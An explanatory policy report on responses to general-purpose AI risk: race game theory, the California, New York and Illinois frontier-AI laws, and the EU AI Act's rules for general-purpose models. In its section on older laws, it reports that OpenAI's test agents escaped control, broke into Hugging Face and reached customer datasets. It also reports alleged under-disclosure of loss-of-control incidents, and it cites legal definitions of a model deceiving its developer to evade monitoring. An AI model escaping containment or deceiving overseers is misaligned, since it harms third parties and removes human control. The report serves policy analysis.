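# Policy responses to risks from general-purpose AI: local, research-based, collective and international, and what stands in their way

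## The risks and the four kinds of response

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, unlike a program that only detects payment fraud. A large language model, for example, which learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it, can draft a contract, write software, translate a poem and explain a chemical reaction. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Legislators, researchers, companies and diplomats have proposed many ways to limit the risks of these systems. Most of the proposals are of four kinds: rules made by a single jurisdiction, research into safer models, collective restraint by developers, and agreements between states.

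Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the risks by what causes the harm. In misuse, people do damage on purpose, for instance by using a model to help design a pathogen or automate an attack on a power grid. In misalignment, the model itself pursues something its makers did not intend. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it. Systemic risks build up as whole societies adopt AI, even if nobody misuses it and the models work as intended. They include mass unemployment, the concentration of power and a growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction. Grey and Segerie count accidents as an amplifier rather than a separate category, because an accident can make any of the other risks more likely or more severe. Competitive pressure and failures of coordination are also amplifiers. They admit that the sorting is rough, because many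 of the more than 1,600 risks in one catalogue fit no single category.

A single actor has little power to contain these risks. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, points out that people can also modify the weights and train models covertly. A company cannot recover control of its weights once it has published them or a thief has taken them. Developers also sell access over the internet, often to customers in countries whose courts have little power over the seller. If one developer withholds a dangerous model, a competitor may build an equivalent a few months later.

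The developer also does not pay for all the harm it might cause. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observed that AI can hurt people who never bought the product, and that the damage could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. A developer that answers only to its customers and shareholders will therefore spend less on prevention than the public would want. Their argument assumes that being first to market brings at least a moderate advantage, since developers have less reason to hurry without one.

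### What each kind of response needs

A localised response is a rule, or the enforcement of one, in a single jurisdiction, which may be a US state, a country, or the European Union acting for its own market. It needs both legal authority over the developer and officials who understand the technology. Regulators who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead governments to compete for them. Relocation is less of a concern where the law applies to anyone who sells in a market, since a company that moves its offices usually still wants to sell there.

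Research-based responses are scientific work that makes models safer or makes it possible to check their safety or their developers' conduct. The result has to be effective, and developers have to adopt it. They may never adopt a technique that works well but doubles the cost of running a model.

A response is collective when several developers adopt a restraint or a shared practice together, with or without a law. This requires mutual confidence among rivals. Companies can agree on a minimum standard for safety testing and still compete on everything else, and competition law gives them good reason to keep the agreement separate from their commercial decisions. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes from other industries. Observers generally rate the US nuclear operators' inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.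 One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. If so, the more successful collective response relied on a localised one.

An international response is a commitment, channel, institution or treaty between states. States have to agree to it, and for anything beyond a declaration they also need verification, a way to check whether the other parties are keeping their word. Possible methods include satellite observation of data centres and outside auditors. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists policy proposals along similar lines, including safety practices inside laboratories, domestic institutions, and bilateral and multilateral agreements.

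### Two older ways of dividing the field

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, classified solutions by how many AI systems they make safe. A local solution covers one system, for example by aligning it with human values or confining it to a closed environment. A global solution covers every AI anyone might build. "Local" here does not refer to jurisdiction. A perfect alignment method would be local even if its inventors published it worldwide, because nobody would be obliged to use it.

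Turchin and colleagues put global solutions into four groups: no advanced AI, because of a ban or something harsher; one AI that prevents the creation of others; many AIs that keep each other in check; and humans who merge with AI or work inside it. Much of this is speculative, and they reject some of the options they survey, such as a nuclear strike on research centres, as impractical and morally unacceptable. They also doubt that a ban could work in a divided world, since enforcing one would take something close to a world government. The more durable part of the paper is its discussion of how a local solution becomes global. Something outside the solution, such as an international agreement, can spread it to other developers, or the first AI built on it can become so powerful that no other matters. Anyone who finds the second route alarming has to take the first seriously, so safety research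 alone is not enough.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided the responses differently in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, a post on the website Arbital. Technical approaches narrow the gap in efficiency between safe systems and the best unsafe ones. Social approaches, which range from informal norms among engineers to international restrictions, stop people from using the unsafe systems while a gap remains. Christiano thinks that any solution needs some of both, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

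Christiano estimates roughly how large an efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI systems society could handle. Society can probably cope if unsafe systems are 10% more efficient, since researchers' preference for decent projects and slightly tougher regulation might make up the difference. It probably cannot cope with a tenfold gap. In today's economy, a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply its holder's relative influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a small amount of cheating would soon give the cheaters more influence than everyone who complied. Christiano therefore thinks the most valuable technical progress would raise safe systems from about 10% of the efficiency of unsafe ones to about 90%. Going from 1% to 10% would still leave a gap too large for any plausible political response, and gains beyond 90% hardly matter. These figures are guesses and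 assume fairly gradual progress. If AI went from unremarkable to radically superhuman in weeks, a careful leader might be able to use a very inefficient safe system, provided no rival was close behind.

### The collective action problem in numbers

A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain from restraint, but each has reason not to restrain itself alone. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or to race, with these invented payoffs (A's comes first in each pair):

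| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. So slowing is rational only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will slow will therefore race. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2, instead of the 4 each would have got if both had slowed.

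Askell and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is *p*. The other four are payoffs: a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss for the developer that slows alone, a smaller prize for the one that races alone, and a worse result when both race. In the table above, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the direction listed lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/2. Trust and payoffs also affect each other, because a developer that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to expect restraint.

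If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2. Slowing is worth 4*p*, which is greater only if *p* exceeds 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, slowing is never rational, however much the two developers trust each other. A penalty *s* on any developer that races changes the condition to *p* > 2 − *s*. A penalty of 0.5 is too small to matter, because *p* would still have to exceed 1.5. With a penalty of 1.5, slowing is rational if the developer is more than 50% confident that its rival will slow too. With a penalty above 2, the developer does better to slow whatever its rival does. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can all serve as the penalty.

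Real developers choose more than once, and they can slow down by degrees. Askell and colleagues think the one-shot version is too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build reputations and punish betrayals. But a company may be unsure whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and it can skimp on safety without meaning to.

### Which game describes AI

If the payoff for racing alone is 3, the table describes an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt (after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a rabbit alone but a stag only together). Each player wants to slow down if the other will, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. If the payoff is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even when the players trust each other completely. Inspections and credible promises may therefore be enough to solve an assurance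 game, whereas a prisoner's dilemma played once needs something that changes the payoffs.

Those who see a prisoner's dilemma usually start from rivalry between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. In this model, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country cuts safety work to the bare minimum. The result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides. Dasdan is more careful and claims there is a prisoner's dilemma only where certain payoff conditions hold. He also draws on Thomas Schelling's work to describe an effect that two-player tables don't show. If the gain from racing is fixed and the harm spreads over everyone, each racer bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of players grows, so the temptation to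 race gets stronger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main argument for racing is also a reason not to race. Advocates of racing assume that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a system would also endanger the state that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. States that understood this would prefer that nobody built it, and would race only if they expected others to. Verification that is far from perfect could then be enough, because the more valuable joint restraint is, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will hold back. (In the table above, raising the payoff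 for joint slowing from 4 to 10 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 2/9.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise set out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, and add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also prefers the stag hunt as a model, though mainly because of what countries could gain from cooperating.

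The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is a good reply to people who share its starting assumptions. It is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on leaders on both sides believing the danger is that large. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. In that case, a state that cared only about its survival would build the system.

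In other models, the answer depends on the numbers. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the research organisation RAND, assigns a payoff *A* to the country that develops artificial general intelligence first and a payoff *B* to the other. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because the technology is riskier. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a coordination game in which joint caution is stable if *c* is 3. Joint acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is, because both countries lose the full *c* once one accelerates, and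 the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those they would like to relax.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must look before a state would rather pause. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, the technology is almost certainly feasible, and a safe victory is worth 1, the paper's formulas imply that both race when they put the harm from a catastrophe below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses only if the other does, and above that each pauses regardless. A large capability gap can produce a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition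 on superintelligence, but they concede that competition still dominates today. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses only once.

There may also be no dilemma in the short run. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each earn 2 per round if both cut corners and 1 if both play safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and neither player regrets the race while it lasts. The dilemma appears only over the whole contest, where constant safety is worth 59 and constant corner-cutting is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Safety is worth more once the accumulated risk of disaster passes about 13%, but a company that judges itself by its quarterly results might never notice this.

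In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* with that call in mind. The paper models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. If the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models advance. In between, both are equilibria. In one example from that middle range, a leader whose rival never slows earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it slows for a while. That difference of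 under 2% is enough to make slowing alone a mistake. Secrecy narrows the range of conditions under which pacing can hold, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a lead before its rival can respond. Even where pacing is an equilibrium, a leader that starts too far ahead of safety keeps racing.

The payoffs in all these models are assumed, not measured, so the models cannot settle which game AI developers and states are in. The conditional models still seem closer to the truth than either fixed label, because they allow rivals to move from one game to the other as their view of the danger changes. They also suggest that a penalty on racing is a safe measure to pursue, because it helps in both games. A penalty of 1.5 makes restraint possible when the payoff from racing alone is 5, and when that payoff is 3, the same penalty cuts the required confidence from 2/3 to 1/6. Better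 verification helps a great deal in the assurance game, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it does little unless somebody is ready to act on what the inspectors find.

Nine cases, most of them ongoing in 2026, illustrate the four kinds of response. Three are local: the laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier developers; the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models; and the US federal government's actions after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The research-based case is safety research. Two are collective: the companies' safety frameworks and joint commitments, and the 2026 campaign to slow frontier development, which also asks governments for help. Three are international: the talks between the United States and China on AI incidents and superintelligence; the AI summits and United Nations bodies, with their shared scientific assessments; and the proposals for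 a treaty.

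## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so the main American tests of localised regulation have been in the states. California, New York and Illinois now each have a law regulating the companies that train these models. The three laws are similar, and all require much less than California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

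### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million. It also covered expensive fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Its most disputed provision might have required developers to shut down a model completely, along with copies and lightly modified versions, if it crossed certain risk thresholds.

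SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that build no models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the bill's obligations for outside auditors and operators of large computing clusters. Cluster operators would have had "know-your-customer" duties like those of banks. Regulating them is attractive because they can notice a large training run before the model is finished. European legislators did not consider a shutdown duty or obligations for compute providers when they wrote the EU's AI Act. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

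Many AI companies opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the reason he gave was almost the opposite of theirs. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

That argument supports a wider law, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is narrower. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. An early draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that clause. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will advise every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the definitions still fit the technology. Industry opposition probably explains SB 53's narrow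 scope better than the veto message does.

### What survived

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, testing by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote its findings into SB 53 the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill that September.

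New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. Its House of Representatives passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

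All three laws cover the same companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, must report serious incidents to the state, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects its model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. Large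 developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from these internal models, normally every three months.

The texts from California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the Californian law, defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

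The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
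| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, developers must report it within 24 hours in all three states. Otherwise, the deadline in New York and Illinois is 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

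California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. In Illinois, these employees can tell state or federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on what has been done about a complaint. CSIS calls the removal of such protection from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity, since it costs little. But New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's office an advantage over a fixed statute by letting it write regulations and add reporting requirements as it learns what it needs.

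Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small would not deter a company with much to gain from racing.

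The fines also do not punish racing. A company can be fined for failing to publish or report something, making a misleading statement, breaking its own framework or, in Illinois, skipping the audit. None of the laws forbids training or releasing a dangerous model. They therefore help with the collective action problem mainly by letting a developer read what its rivals have promised, knowing that a false promise is illegal. That can raise trust a little, which helps only if each company would rather slow down with the others than be the only one racing.

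### The comparison of nine frameworks

CSIS compared nine sets of rules. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a transparency law Anthropic proposed.

Four duties recur across the regulatory frameworks. A developer should have a written safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the risks of its models and act to reduce them. Nearly all the regulatory frameworks also include some protection for model weights, and CSIS notes that its absence from Anthropic's proposal is surprising.

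The frameworks differ in scope. SB 1047 imposed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. The American bills mostly set high thresholds for compute, cost or revenue, whereas the EU sets a lower threshold and can designate smaller models individually. Every American bill covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks, and most now cover loss of control. The EU also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation. The American bills use "catastrophic" only for very high death tolls or losses, while the EU's definition of a serious incident includes disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

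The agreement on duties shows what leading companies can accept, which may or may not be what would prevent a disaster. CSIS attributes the agreement to "coevolution": the same few companies commented on most of these texts, and some of the same experts helped with several. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. The findings at the start of SB 53 also state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator and cites a 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm.

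The compute threshold deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to guess which companies the law covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Because of the secrecy, the first figure is almost certainly too low. SB 53 at least requires the Department of Technology to consider whether people outside the company could verify any new definitions it recommends.

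A threshold based on compute can also miss efficient models. An early version of the RAISE Act would have covered some of them by including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, if the compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of such a model in January 2025. New York's legislators later removed it. They may have been right to, because a developer could have reached the same capability with another technique and stayed outside the law.

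### Why only Illinois kept the audit

Over the course of a year, legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement from both bills. California's SB 53, written by Wiener, did not include it at first, gained it in July 2025 and lost it again before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act started with the requirement, but companies objected fiercely and the final text left it out. Both states now only require developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. CSIS interprets this as a sign that legislators had not agreed on how to handle the issue, which is true but does not explain why the audit requirement fared better in Illinois.

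Timing may be part of the explanation. By 2026 the large developers already had to write frameworks for California, so an audit was the main thing Illinois added, and legislators postponed it until 2028. After Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, concern about frontier models had also grown, even within a federal administration that opposed most regulation. Other states may not follow Illinois. Michigan's bill would also require an audit, but CSIS thinks legislators might soften or remove it.

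The audit's limited scope probably helped too. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, the auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can recommend better compliance procedures, but cannot fail a company because its standards are too low.

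The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To guard against this, the Senate's text bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that this happen on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

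These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants the contract again therefore has a reason to be lenient, and so few people can judge frontier safety work that many will hope to work for the same few clients. It would be better for the state to choose the auditor and charge the developers. Illinois and New York already make large developers share the cost of administering their laws, so they have a way to collect the money.

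Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, so outsiders will see only part of the result. The state is also entitled only to a redacted version. A bad audit could still embarrass the developer, and it would give the attorney general a starting point for an investigation, which is more than either of the other two states will have.

### Thin documents and small agencies

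A company can publish a vague framework and still comply with the law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics but sets no minimum standard. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires the description to be "in detail". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already criticized xAI's draft framework from early 2025 as vague. The draft applied only to unspecified future models and did not explain how the company would choose its safety measures.

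Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks may lead them to write weaker ones. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular test before every release and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both skip the test, only the first has clearly broken the law, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next time. The laws limit this by requiring a developer that weakens its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so journalists and competitors can compare the two versions. It is hard to say this early whether the fear of embarrassment will outweigh the legal risk.

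It is also doubtful that the states can evaluate the reports they receive. California's go to an emergency services office and New York's to a financial regulator, neither of which has much experience with machine learning. New York charges developers to fund its new office, so the office does not compete with schools and roads for money. Hiring will be harder, because the people it needs can earn far more at the companies it oversees. All three laws also leave room for a federal body to do some of this work. New York and California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires comparable outside audits.

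Supporters of the state laws reply that states are useful places to test policies. CSIS argues that state legislatures have tried heavy and light versions of the same idea, and that the core elements of the versions that passed are now inspiring a possible federal bill. In remarks reported by the Daily Herald, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but have been unwilling to.

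The state experiment has provided evidence mostly about what legislation can pass and very little about safety. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the anonymised annual summaries begin only in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If Congress overrides the state laws before these summaries appear, as advocates of federal preemption want, it won't know whether the laws worked.

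For frontier developers, the California, New York and Illinois laws come close to a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds. Their definitions match almost word for word, and a company that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit has dealt with most of the differences. Illinois also forbids its own cities to regulate frontier models. Critics of state regulation object that companies will face a different law in every state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write of an "emerging patchwork", but that description is less accurate for frontier developers.

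Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois, so leaving them would be expensive. A few legislatures have therefore been able to set terms for companies that sell everywhere, which is the clearest success of the state approach so far. The states still can't regulate a developer that does no business in them.

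### Using older laws in court

California's most forceful action so far has relied on statutes that predate the AI industry. In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

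The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face called. Meanwhile, OpenAI assured the public that its testing was under strict control. The company later told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

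No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and its stronger safeguards.

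The two statutes on the complaint's first page are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisances. Neither mentions AI. The choice makes sense in view of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing of the sort happened at Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI could argue that agents in a hacking test fall under that exclusion, and California could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking and not escape. A law written for frontier AI may therefore not have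 required a report of the best-known loss of control so far. (A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice.)

The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $400,000. Another method, such as counting the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. But the orders Bonta wants matter more than the fines. They would require OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger to the public. A judge who agreed could impose requirements on testing and monitoring that the legislature has never enacted. However, such an order comes after the damage, takes a long time to win and applies only to the defendant.

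A second, much broader lawsuit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal, a trade publication for insurers, reported that the case also relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about a threat to humanity.

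The nonprofits' case looks much weaker than the state's. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to have lost money or property before they can sue. Bonta can also cite a specific attack and assurances, whereas the nonprofits want a judge to halt an industry over harms that mostly have not happened yet. An injunction would also bind five American companies while their competitors in China and elsewhere continued.

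## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union regulates frontier models through its AI Act, which applies to any company that sells in the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the part on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Unlike the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, the Commission can, without first suing, order a company to make a model safer or take it off the market. It gained these powers on August 2, 2026, and by early December it had publicly used only the mildest.

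### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A model that could do both, along with thousands of other tasks, had no obvious place in that scheme. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to this gap, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose models.

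In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, believes that French and German lobbying weakened the final rules. The compromise reached that December kept binding duties, but applied the demanding ones only to the most capable models and left the details to a code that companies would help to shape. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for new models began a year later. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

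### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. The Act's definition depends on whether a model can competently perform many distinct tasks and whether others can build it into their own products. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) discuss this definition at length in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Models with freely available weights are exempt from the first two duties unless they fall into the upper tier.

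The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) summarise the legal definition in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, and it must significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than Grey and Segerie's use of the term, since it includes help with building a biological weapon.

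The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's capabilities, its size and how many people and businesses use it.

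### From four duties to a list of steps

Article 55 of the Act sets out the upper tier's duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from nearly a thousand participants and completed it in July 2025.

A provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code requires every signatory to examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of control. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Wang and colleagues doubt that such evaluations reveal much, because a general-purpose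 model has no single task to test it against and benchmark results often have only a tenuous connection to performance in real use. Their objection has less force for a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a computer, because testers can let it try. (The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test of that sort.)

The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, it writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and specifies in advance which levels are acceptable. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that applies the framework to the model. If a risk is unacceptable even with safeguards, a signatory must not go ahead. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such rule. However, each company chooses which levels of risk to accept, so a lax developer can approve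 a model that a careful one would hold back. The main protection is that the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can object.

The third duty is to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt, so the rule would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, which California's definition of a critical incident may have missed.

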